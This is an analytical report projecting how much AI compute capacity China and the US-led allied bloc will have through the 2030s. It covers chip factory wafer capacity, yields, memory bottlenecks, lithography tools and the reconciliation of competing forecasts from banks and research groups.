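# Projections of AI Inputs in China and the Allied Democracies Through the 2030s

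## What is being projected, and how the two sides are compared

Artificial intelligence depends on physical and human resources as well as ideas. Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Factories make the chips with high-precision machines, data centres house them, power stations supply the electricity, and scientists and engineers work at every stage. These resources are the AI inputs. China is building them up quickly, and so is the United States, with allies that make many of the essential parts. Banks, consultancies and research groups publish forecasts of how much of each input the two sides will have in the late 2020s and, less often, in the 2030s.

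The forecasts are not directly comparable. One analyst counts silicon wafers, another finished chips, and another gigawatts of electricity. Some measure China against its own needs and others against a single American company, so two forecasters can agree about every factory in China and still seem to contradict each other.

### Why each input can hold up the rest

Compute, the amount of calculation that chips can perform, is the usual measure of AI hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists it as one of three drivers of progress at the frontier, along with better algorithms and more data. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Growth at that rate soon strains the supply of chips and electricity. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and the largest training runs of 2030 may draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (one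 gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor).

The two sides are short of different inputs. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, find that energy holds back new data centres outside China, while China has power to spare but too few advanced chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and electricity, and that the American edge rests on compute alone. If that is right, combining the inputs into one score would be misleading. Spare electricity is of little use without chips, and extra engineers help only as far as they can design better chips, raise factory output or get more out of existing hardware.

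### What an AI chip consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. In an AI chip, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the data. Both rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of very fine wires. Blackwell, a recent chip from the American company Nvidia, has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

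Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto round silicon wafers, a step called lithography. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), which draws finer lines, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and labelled in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same space, though it no longer matches the size of any part of a transistor. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. TSMC of Taiwan will fit about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

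Some dies on every wafer have flaws. The share that work is called the yield, and it drops steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, yield equals e^(−D × A), where D is the number of flaws per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same factory, only about 12% of AI dies of 800 square millimetres would work.

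Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built its 2025 flagship from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and its successor from two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. At the flaw rate in the phone example, the formula gives a yield of 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller.

### From wafers to compute

The quantities multiply:

compute made per year = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × performance per chip

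The standard measure of a chip factory's capacity is wafer starts per month. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. A factory that starts 1,000 wafers a month therefore makes the logic dies for 300,000 chips a year. If each chip does arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, the year's output is equivalent to 150,000 H100s. Half the H100's speed is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's Ascend 950.

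That figure is an upper limit, because output depends on whichever component runs out first. The version of the Ascend 950 with HBM uses four stacks per chip, so 300,000 chips need 1.2 million stacks. If Huawei can get only 400,000 stacks, it can finish only 100,000 chips, however many logic wafers it has. A memory shortage may already have limited output in this way. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million logic dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Packaging can also run short, and a failed package wastes the good dies inside it.

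Forecasts of AI chip production depend on which input they start from. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* starts from SMIC's wafers and die yields. Epoch AI starts from memory because it expects memory to be the scarce input through 2028, and it warns that its figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first. If memory or packaging limits production, even an accurate forecast of logic wafers may be far too high as a forecast of AI chips.

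The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts chips of different strength on one scale. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. This compares only theoretical arithmetic speed, so it leaves out memory speed, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 but only twice the memory bandwidth of the version with HBM. The measure also leaves out software, which is a weakness for Huawei. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

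Yearly output is a flow, while the stock is all the chips that have accumulated and still run. While output doubles every year, the latest year's chips make up about half of the stock, so the two measures give similar comparisons. Once growth slows, they diverge, because an early leader keeps its accumulated stock. China's chip production also differs from the supply it can use, since Chinese firms import chips, smuggle them and rent chips located abroad.

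### Who counts as the allied side

Rhodium Group's study compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. In this report, "the allied bloc" means these members. Membership is fixed, so any change in the lead comes from a change in what the two sides have. Treating these countries as a bloc assumes that they work toward the same goals, though Rhodium Group acknowledges that their attitudes to China differ.

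Taiwan and South Korea, two of the bloc's smaller members, supply many of its chips. Taiwan's TSMC has more than eleven times as much capacity at nodes below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC together have at 7 nanometres. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of the market for HBM, and the American company Micron has the rest. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but it could make very few of them without Taiwan and South Korea. The allied lead in chips therefore depends on the bloc as a whole, and a war or blockade around Taiwan would reduce it immediately.

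Much of the best modelling compares companies instead, using Nvidia to represent one side and Huawei the other. Huawei is the more representative of the two. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of the HBM made by CXMT, the main Chinese producer, while Nvidia gets 52% of the world's. If the other companies on each side turned their memory into compute at similar rates, the gap between the blocs would be nearly one and a half times the gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

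### Three ways to measure a lead

A lead can be measured as a ratio gap (one side's quantity divided by the other's), an absolute gap (the difference between the two quantities), or a time lag (the number of years one side trails the other). These measures can move in different directions. In the invented example below, allied output doubles every year and Chinese output grows even faster.

| Year | Allied output | Chinese output | Ratio gap | Absolute gap | Time lag |
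|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 | 19 | 4.3 years |
| 2030 | 320 | 40 | 8 to 1 | 280 | 3 years |

China has closed more than half of the ratio gap, even though the absolute gap is almost fifteen times as large as before. The ratio falls whenever China's growth rate is higher than the allies'. The absolute gap keeps growing until China also adds more units each year than the allies do, and here the allies added 300 while China added 39.

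The time lag in the table is the number of doublings between the two sides multiplied by the time the leader takes to double. China's 40 in 2030 is what the allies made in 2027, so the lag is three years. If the allies had doubled only every two years, the same ratio of eight would have meant a lag of six years. The ratio can also grow while the lag stays about the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei's best chip to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even as the ratio between them rises from about 7 to about 17.5 by 2027.

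The best measure depends on the use. The ratio suits a contest for market share. The absolute gap shows how many more models one side could train, or how many more users it could serve. The time lag is most useful for concerns about a particular capability, because it shows when the follower will have the compute that the leader used to reach it. The follower may reach the capability sooner than that, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite an improvement of about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. At threefold, a developer with an eighth of the necessary compute would need about two years to reach a fixed target without adding chips, provided it had the same algorithms as everyone else.

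### Why self-sufficiency is a different question

Many forecasts about China give a self-sufficiency ratio rather than either of these gaps or the lag. The ratio is domestic supply of a good divided by domestic demand for it, and it has long been used in agriculture. Clapp (2017), in *Food self-sufficiency*, gives the standard formula as production divided by production plus imports minus exports. She also shows that the ratio reveals little about whether people have enough to eat. Japan grows only about 40% of its calories and has hardly any hunger, while Chad and Zambia produce close to what they consume and have a great deal of hunger.

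The denominator in that formula is a country's total supply, including imports. If imports stopped, the ratio would rise to 100% without the country producing any more grain.

*China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), published in December by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that domestic chips would take about 50% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and imports such as Nvidia's H200 about 30%. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published by August, raised the domestic share for the same year to nearly 90% and called H200 shipments highly uncertain. If domestic makers sold only as many chips as first forecast, and all other sales fell by nine-tenths, the domestic share would still rise from 50% to just over 90%. Domestic production probably did grow as well, since TrendForce describes progress in fabrication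 and packaging, but the share alone doesn't show by how much.

Market shares also don't show how powerful the chips are. Chinese makers had nearly 41% of the market in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026). That share is based on a count of about 4 million cards shipped, in which a weak card counts as much as a strong one.

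A ratio that divides supply by an independent estimate of demand is more reliable, because a ban on imports does not automatically raise it. Goldman Sachs uses such a ratio and expects China's shortfall in wafers at 7 nanometres and below to shrink from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035, according to Caixin Global's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* gives the underlying 2035 figures as supply of 410,000 wafers a month and demand of 619,000. But the result depends on the demand estimate, and it still leaves out TSMC.

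Forecasters disagree about whether China will meet its own demand for AI chips. The brokerage Bernstein projects that China's capacity to make them will exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to the news site Forkast. For the same year, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output from Chinese-made memory at around 1% of Nvidia's. Both can be right only if Chinese demand is tiny compared with Nvidia's sales or if the two projections count different things. A country that has adapted to using little compute can meet all of its own demand and still be far behind. McGuire, unlike Bernstein, expects a Chinese shortage that gets worse each year, because the need for compute grows faster than Chinese factories can increase production.

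### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest forecasts extend the current trend and don't account for what might stop it. They are also very sensitive to the starting date. For example, Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth of training compute to 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. If compute grows fivefold each year, these correspond to three and five years of growth.

Bottom-up supply models build a total from its parts, as in the wafer calculation above. They are the most useful kind for comparing the two sides, because a reader who doubts one number can change it and see how the total changes. Their weakness is that errors in the parts multiply too. Epoch AI treats a forecast of memory capacity as the level at the end of each year and allows five months from wafer to finished chip. Those two sensible adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic memory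 to a quarter. Rhodium Group's estimate of logic dies for 2027 ranges from enough for 1.2 million Ascend chips to enough for over 6 million, depending on yield and on how much of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to them.

Official targets are evidence of what a government intends, and they suggest where subsidies will go, but they are a poor guide to how many chips will exist. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, a goal that Rhodium Group calls vague and difficult to quantify. Company roadmaps deserve some of the same caution, and they affect the supply models because both McGuire and Epoch AI take the performance of future chips largely from what Huawei and Nvidia have announced. Schedules slip on the allied side as well, and Epoch AI notes reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra systems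 have moved to 2028.

A conditional scenario describes what would happen under a given assumption, without estimating how likely that assumption is. For example, McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. This calculation can be sound even if the chips are never sold. Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2035 are also conditional, and its analysts state explicitly that the scenarios are not predictions.

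Few of the detailed models reach the 2030s. McGuire's stops in 2027, Epoch AI's stops in 2028 with a much rougher scenario for 2030, and Rhodium Group's electricity estimates end in 2030. Goldman's wafer forecast is one of the few that run to 2035, so figures for the mid-2030s often rest on a single bank's assumptions. Most models stop earlier partly because a chip factory takes three to five years to build. Most of the plants that will supply chips in 2030 already exist or are under construction, but companies have yet to decide on many of those that will supply them in 2035.

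## Advanced chip factories: how many wafers each side will be able to process

Every AI chip starts on a logic wafer, and few companies can process wafers at 7 nanometres or below. TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so in the allied bloc. In China only SMIC does so in volume, although Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, and several plants linked to Huawei are preparing to do the same. Forecasts of Chinese capacity usually count everything at 7 nanometres and below as advanced. This is a low threshold for the allied bloc, where TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018. Goujon and colleagues note that TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below.

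### How much capacity China has now

Estimates of China's present capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The study describes this estimate as conservative, and it excludes Huawei's own plants. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, and some reports suggested that its plants' combined capacity could overtake SMIC's in 2026. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, however, cites two people who put the whole country's current output at less than 20,000 wafers.

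The estimates may differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure usable output. A plant that starts 45,000 wafers a month at a yield of 40% produces as many working chips as 18,000 wafers would at a perfect yield. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as tool purchases.

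A client note from the Swiss bank UBS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. These numbers more likely describe the capacity Chinese plants add each year, because the note refers to "capacity expansion", although the article treats them as China's total capacity at all nodes from 28 nanometres down. If so, China added about as much in 2025 alone as Patel and colleagues think SMIC had in total.

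SMIC had strong demand and trouble with equipment in 2026. It ran at 93.7% of its capacity across all nodes in the second quarter and told customers that prices would rise (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Yet SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some tools the company had bought early might stand idle for the year because the equipment that goes with them had not arrived. He expected total monthly capacity to grow by about 40,000 wafers in 2026, and Tom's Hardware thinks much of that will go to older chips. The 15,000 extra advanced wafers that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would fit within his total.

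### Forecasts and targets up to 2030

Goldman Sachs has since forecast much faster growth. *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) reports that Goldman expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year from 2026 to 2031, then 20,000 a year until 2035. The second row of the table adds those amounts to the SemiAnalysis figure for 2025, though Goldman's own figure for that year may be lower.

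| Wafers a month at advanced nodes | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, forecast by Patel and colleagues | 45,000 | 80,000 | – | – |
| SMIC, with Goldman's yearly additions | 45,000 | 105,000–145,000 | 195,000–295,000 | 305,000–425,000 |
| All of China, target reported by UBS | – | 150,000–160,000 | – | – |
| All of China, targets reported by Nikkei Asia | under 20,000 | about 100,000 | about 600,000 | – |

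Goldman forecasts roughly twice the pace that SemiAnalysis did a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Zhao's statement, at least for 2026. If SMIC adds capacity for only 40,000 wafers across all nodes, it can add 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers only by giving them nearly all of the new capacity. Goldman's forecast for the first year therefore looks high, unless it also counts plants that SMIC leaves out of its total.

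To reach the 2030 target of 600,000 wafers from 100,000 in 2027, China would have to add about 167,000 a year, three to six times what Goldman expects of SMIC. Nikkei Asia cites one person as its source for the 500,000-wafer addition and doubts that China can get enough tools for it. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told the paper that Chinese chipmakers would find it very hard to expand quickly under the present restrictions. The target is better evidence of how much the government is willing to spend than of how many wafers China will be able to process.

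### The Goldman forecast for 2035

In August 2026, Goldman forecast that China's supply of logic chips at 7 nanometres and below would fall 34% short of demand in 2035, making China 66% self-sufficient (财新网, *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%*, 2026). Goldman expects supply to grow by 46% a year from 2025, reaching 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, while demand grows by 17% a year to 619,000.

Working backwards from those growth rates gives demand of about 129,000 wafers a month in 2025 and supply of only about 10,000, far below the SemiAnalysis estimate of 45,000 for SMIC alone. But Goldman puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. The bank may therefore be adjusting supply for yield, by counting the perfect wafers that would give the same number of working chips.

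If Goldman's figure of 410,000 counts wafers after yield losses, Chinese plants would have to start about 547,000 wafers a month at the 75% yield it expects in 2035. SMIC would reach 425,000 at most, so Huawei, Hua Hong and others would have to provide at least 120,000. If Goldman is counting wafers before yield losses, SMIC could supply most or all of them alone, but a quarter of the chips would be faulty. In that case, if demand is measured in wafers from TSMC, where yields can exceed 90%, China's working chips would cover about 55% of its needs instead of 66%.

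The share of demand that China can meet in 2035 is sensitive to both SMIC's yield and the growth of demand. Goldman expects the yield to reach 50% in 2030 and later 75%. If it stayed at 50%, China's after-yield supply would be about 273,000 wafers a month instead of 410,000, enough to meet only 44% of demand. A supply of 410,000 would also cover only 44% if demand grew by 22% a year instead of 17%, reaching about 940,000 wafers a month in 2035.

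The 17% figure may be too low. Goldman expects the number of wafers needed for AI servers to grow by 42% a year, or 33-fold over the decade. Since total demand in 2035 is projected to be only 619,000 wafers a month, AI servers can have needed at most about 19,000 a month in 2025, or one-seventh of the total. The rest went into phones, computers and other products, whose slow growth pulls the average down.

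中金在线's *高盛：本土化及AI需求驱动中国半导体行业发展 预计2030年行业资本开支达820亿美元* (2026) reports that Goldman expects the Chinese market for AI chips to grow by 69% a year and reach $678 billion in 2030. Over five years, that rate would multiply spending by almost 14, while 42% annual growth in wafers would multiply their number by less than 6. Higher prices or a burst of wafer growth early in the decade could account for some of the difference. If they do not account for all of it, China will need more wafers than Goldman assumes and the shortfall will be larger than 34%.

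Goldman also forecasts that the Chinese chip industry will invest $82 billion in 2030, part of which will go to memory and older chips. That is 79% more than it forecast a year earlier, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026), so the earlier figure must have been about $46 billion. The size of the revision suggests that the AI boom has greatly changed Chinese plans. It also suggests caution about any figure for 2035, since Goldman's forecast for 2030 changed so much in a year.

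### The allied buildout

On the allied side, Goldman also forecasts TSMC's capacity. In October 2026 the bank expected TSMC to be able to process 200,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and 140,000 at 2 nanometres by the end of 2027, rising to 220,000 and 200,000 a year later, as reported by 许 in *高盛上调台积电2028年资本开支至980亿美元，AI扩产周期拉长到2032年后*. TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity is growing quickly. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) had it heading for 100,000 in August.

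These two processes alone would give TSMC 340,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 420,000 at the end of 2028. With Goldman's additions, SMIC would have roughly 125,000 and 165,000 at its less advanced nodes on the same dates. TSMC's capacity would go from 2.7 times SMIC's to 2.5 times, while its lead would grow from 215,000 wafers a month to 255,000. The allied total would also include TSMC's 5- and 7-nanometre lines and everything Samsung and Intel make.

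Goujon and colleagues put TSMC's lead over Huawei and SMIC in mid-2026 at elevenfold, but they include TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, so that figure can't be compared directly with 2.7. At that ratio, if China can process about 45,000 wafers now, TSMC can process about 500,000. If SMIC then grew to 125,000 and TSMC to 600,000, the ratio would fall to about five, but the absolute gap would widen slightly. China is therefore likely to narrow the ratio considerably by 2028, but not the absolute gap.

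The allied side is also spending more. Goldman expects TSMC to invest $64 billion in 2026, $85 billion in 2027 and $98 billion in 2028. TSMC alone would thus spend more in 2027 than the whole Chinese chip industry in 2030. Goldman expects worldwide sales of chipmaking tools to reach $218 billion in 2027, according to 赵 in *高盛大幅上调全球晶圆厂设备支出*. Kim reports Goldman's forecast for China as $53 billion, just under a quarter of that total. Goldman raised its worldwide forecast partly because of stronger demand at Intel and partly because of Terafab, a SpaceX and Tesla chip factory project with commitments of $16.8 billion.

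New plants outside Taiwan have a mixed record of opening on time. TSMC announced in 2020 that its first Arizona plant would start production in 2024. It warned in 2023 of a delay to 2025, but began making 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024. Samsung planned to open a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2024 and later postponed it to 2026. Intel has fallen furthest behind. It promised chips from Ohio in 2025, but early that year postponed production to 2030 or 2031. It also cancelled a large German plant in 2025. In Japan, the government-backed newcomer Rapidus aims for mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027, although it has never made chips in volume. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make chips no more advanced than 12 nanometres, so it doesn't count towards the advanced total.

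Delays like these reduce total capacity less than they might seem to, because most of TSMC's growth is in Taiwan, but they leave the bloc more exposed to a war or blockade there. Further American plants will not reduce that exposure soon. 许 reports that Goldman does not expect TSMC's possible new plant in Texas to reach mass production until after 2032.

### Does the 2% forecast still hold?

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2024 report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), forecasts that in 2032 the United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, and China about 2%.

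The 2% figure for China is almost certainly too low already. For it to be right, everyone else would need 49 times China's capacity. TSMC's lines below 7 nanometres have about 11 times China's capacity, so Samsung, Intel and TSMC's older 7-nanometre lines would have to supply the other 38 times, more than three times as much as TSMC's newer lines. The forecast looks even less accurate for 2027. If SMIC can process 80,000 wafers a month by then, as SemiAnalysis expects, the world total would have to be 4 million for that to be 2%. TSMC's two newest processes will have about a tenth of that total in 2028.

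A more realistic share for SMIC is in the low teens. If all allied plants together could process a million wafers a month at the end of 2028, more than double TSMC's total at 2 and 3 nanometres, SMIC's share would be 12% to 16% with the additions Goldman projects. With the slower growth SemiAnalysis projects, it would be under 10%. Either way, SIA and BCG underestimated how far SMIC could expand with the tools it can still get. However, the share of wafers makes China look stronger than it is.

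### Why equal wafer counts would not mean equal output

A wafer from TSMC carries more transistors than one from SMIC, and more of its chips work. TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometre process, is about twice as dense as N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. At yields of 23% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC, a TSMC wafer has nearly eight times as many transistors in working chips.

TSMC's advantage shrinks as SMIC's yields improve. With Goldman's yields and no change in either company's density, a TSMC wafer would be worth 3.6 SMIC wafers in 2030 and 2.4 in 2035. These figures are rough. Yields depend on die size, so the two companies' averages may cover different mixes of products, and a chip's speed depends on its design as well as its transistor count. Density will also change, since TSMC's 2-nanometre process is denser than N3P and SMIC is developing a successor to its present technology.

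Forecasts for 2028 give TSMC about 2.5 times as many wafers at its two newest processes as SMIC has at 7 nanometres and below. If SMIC's yield is then about 37%, halfway between Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2030, by the same arithmetic TSMC would make about twelve times as many working transistors. China would have less than 8% of the two companies' total, and a smaller share once Samsung, Intel and TSMC's other lines are included. SIA and BCG were badly wrong about China's wafers, though their error is smaller when measured by output.

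The gap would remain even if the allies stopped building factories. If TSMC added no capacity after 2028 and SMIC followed Goldman's forecast to 2035, SMIC would be able to process between 305,000 and 425,000 wafers a month, compared with TSMC's 420,000, with a yield of 75%. TSMC would still make 2.4 to 3.3 times as many working transistors. To catch up, SMIC would need a process that fits many more transistors on each wafer, which is difficult without EUV machines.

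Not all of these wafers go to AI. SMIC makes Huawei's phone chips on the same lines as Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Patel and colleagues observed in 2025 that the phone chips made better business sense because their dies are smaller. Only a modest part of SMIC's advanced capacity therefore went to Ascend. Patel and colleagues calculated that 20,000 wafers a month at most would cover their baseline forecast for Ascend dies, so SMIC could make several times as many Ascend dies by making fewer phone chips.

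China can make that switch more easily because foreign factories meet much of its other demand. The phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi have their processors made at TSMC, and SemiAnalysis suspects that Huawei has obtained server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies. If the United States and Taiwan cut off that supply, SMIC would have to make some of those chips and would have less capacity for AI chips. Government officials also help decide how much capacity each designer receives, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, with Huawei first in line and Cambricon, Alibaba and others behind it.

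TSMC also has to divide its capacity among AI chips, phones, computers and server processors for customers worldwide. The allied advantage in AI chips can therefore be larger or smaller than the advantage in wafers, depending on what each side makes. SMIC can shift wafers to AI more easily than TSMC can, because Beijing can direct it to do so.

### Older chips

China is much stronger in older chips, which AI also needs in large numbers. They manage power, read sensors and control motors, and a single humanoid robot may contain about 1,000 of them. Goujon and colleagues find that China's share of world production of these chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, and they project it will have about half of world capacity by 2030.

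Other counts are lower. The industry association SEMI expects China's share of capacity at older nodes to rise from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2028, according to All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*. For contract chipmaking at all nodes, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030* puts China's share at 21% in 2024 and 30% in 2030. The counts differ because they cover different plants, but in all of them China's share rises steeply.

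Despite this growth, China is not yet self-sufficient in chips generally. By number of chips, it already met about 70% of its own needs in June 2026, according to Goldman's data in 东方财富网's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026). The shortfall by value was still large, because the chips China has to import are the expensive ones. According to Hsiao's *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (2026), Chinese factories filled their older lines, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, mostly by selling to Chinese customers, but remained behind in lithography, in precise measuring equipment and at the most advanced nodes.

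## Chipmaking machines: when China could do without foreign tools

SMIC can add capacity only as fast as it can obtain machines, and most of them still come from abroad. Goujon and colleagues estimate that foreign suppliers have about three quarters of the Chinese market. A chip factory needs every type of tool, so China could do without foreign suppliers only once its own firms make all of them well enough for volume production. Chinese firms are advancing quickly in most types but remain far behind in lithography.

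### How a factory prints a pattern

A chip has dozens of patterned layers, and a factory builds most of them in much the same way:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it.
3. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist. The pattern comes from a plate called a mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image.
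4. A liquid washes away part of the photoresist, leaving the pattern as gaps.
5. An etching tool cuts away the film inside the gaps.
6. Inspection tools measure the result and look for flaws.

The narrowest lines that a single exposure can print depend on the light and the optics:

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. This technique, called immersion, raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a lower numerical aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

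The tightest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process are about 20 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but a DUV machine needs several, a technique called multipatterning. One method splits the pattern between two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart to print, and repeats the exposure and etching for each mask. Another prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin lines for every one printed.

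Multipatterning slows production. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions about China's lithography, sets the threshold for volume production at 140 wafers an hour for immersion DUV and 90 for EUV. At those speeds, if a layer needs three DUV exposures but only one EUV exposure, a DUV machine completes the layer on about 47 wafers an hour and an EUV machine on 90. Multipatterning also lowers yield, because every extra exposure brings more etching and cleaning, and each new pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If 30 extra steps each spoil 1% of the dies, about 74% survive.

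Immersion DUV machines can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres by multipatterning (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). SMIC is trying to reach 5 nanometres the same way but apparently does not yet have a viable yield (AI Futures Project, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, June 2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser than its present one. TSMC is also improving its processes, so its best would remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the decade.

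### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. Multipatterning has probably helped them, since it requires more etching and deposition per wafer. The largest, Naura, makes nearly every type of tool except lithography machines. In late 2025 it overtook Tokyo Electron of Japan and KLA of the United States to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China, Goujon and colleagues report. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted its purchases in 2022. It is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

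Chinese firms find it harder to enter inspection and ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Goldman finds that they have begun to expand into both. Poor inspection tools would hold back a whole factory, because engineers need to find the flaws in order to raise the yield.

Goldman expects local firms' share of the Chinese equipment market by value to rise from 26% in 2025 to 38% in 2028, 东方财富网 reports. According to TrendForce, the bank forecasts total spending of $44.3 billion in 2026 and $60.7 billion in 2028. If the local share in 2026 is no lower than in 2025, these forecasts imply that foreign firms' sales to China will rise from at most $33 billion in 2026 to about $38 billion in 2028, even as their share of the market falls.

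Recent sales suggest a faster change. Over the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales in China grew by 36% a year for the five leading local toolmakers and shrank by 3% a year for the five leading foreign ones, according to Goujon and colleagues. If the whole market followed these rates from 2025, local firms would have 49% of it by 2028. Goldman's 38% is more plausible, because the foreign decline began at the peak of a buying boom and small companies rarely keep growing so fast.

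Neither share measures how close China is to independence. A country that made all its own etching tools but no lithography machines could have a high market share and still be unable to equip a new factory by itself.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

The Dutch company ASML makes nearly 99% of immersion DUV lithography machines and every commercial EUV machine. China's oldest lithography company, SMEE, has worked on DUV since 2002 but has had little success outside packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with links to Huawei, has moved faster, and SMIC began testing one of the firm's immersion machines in 2025.

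In July 2026, Reuters reported that China had started mass-producing immersion machines. TrendForce names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known state-owned company that has brought in teams from several Chinese start-ups. The company has delivered its first five machines, which are going through validation for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

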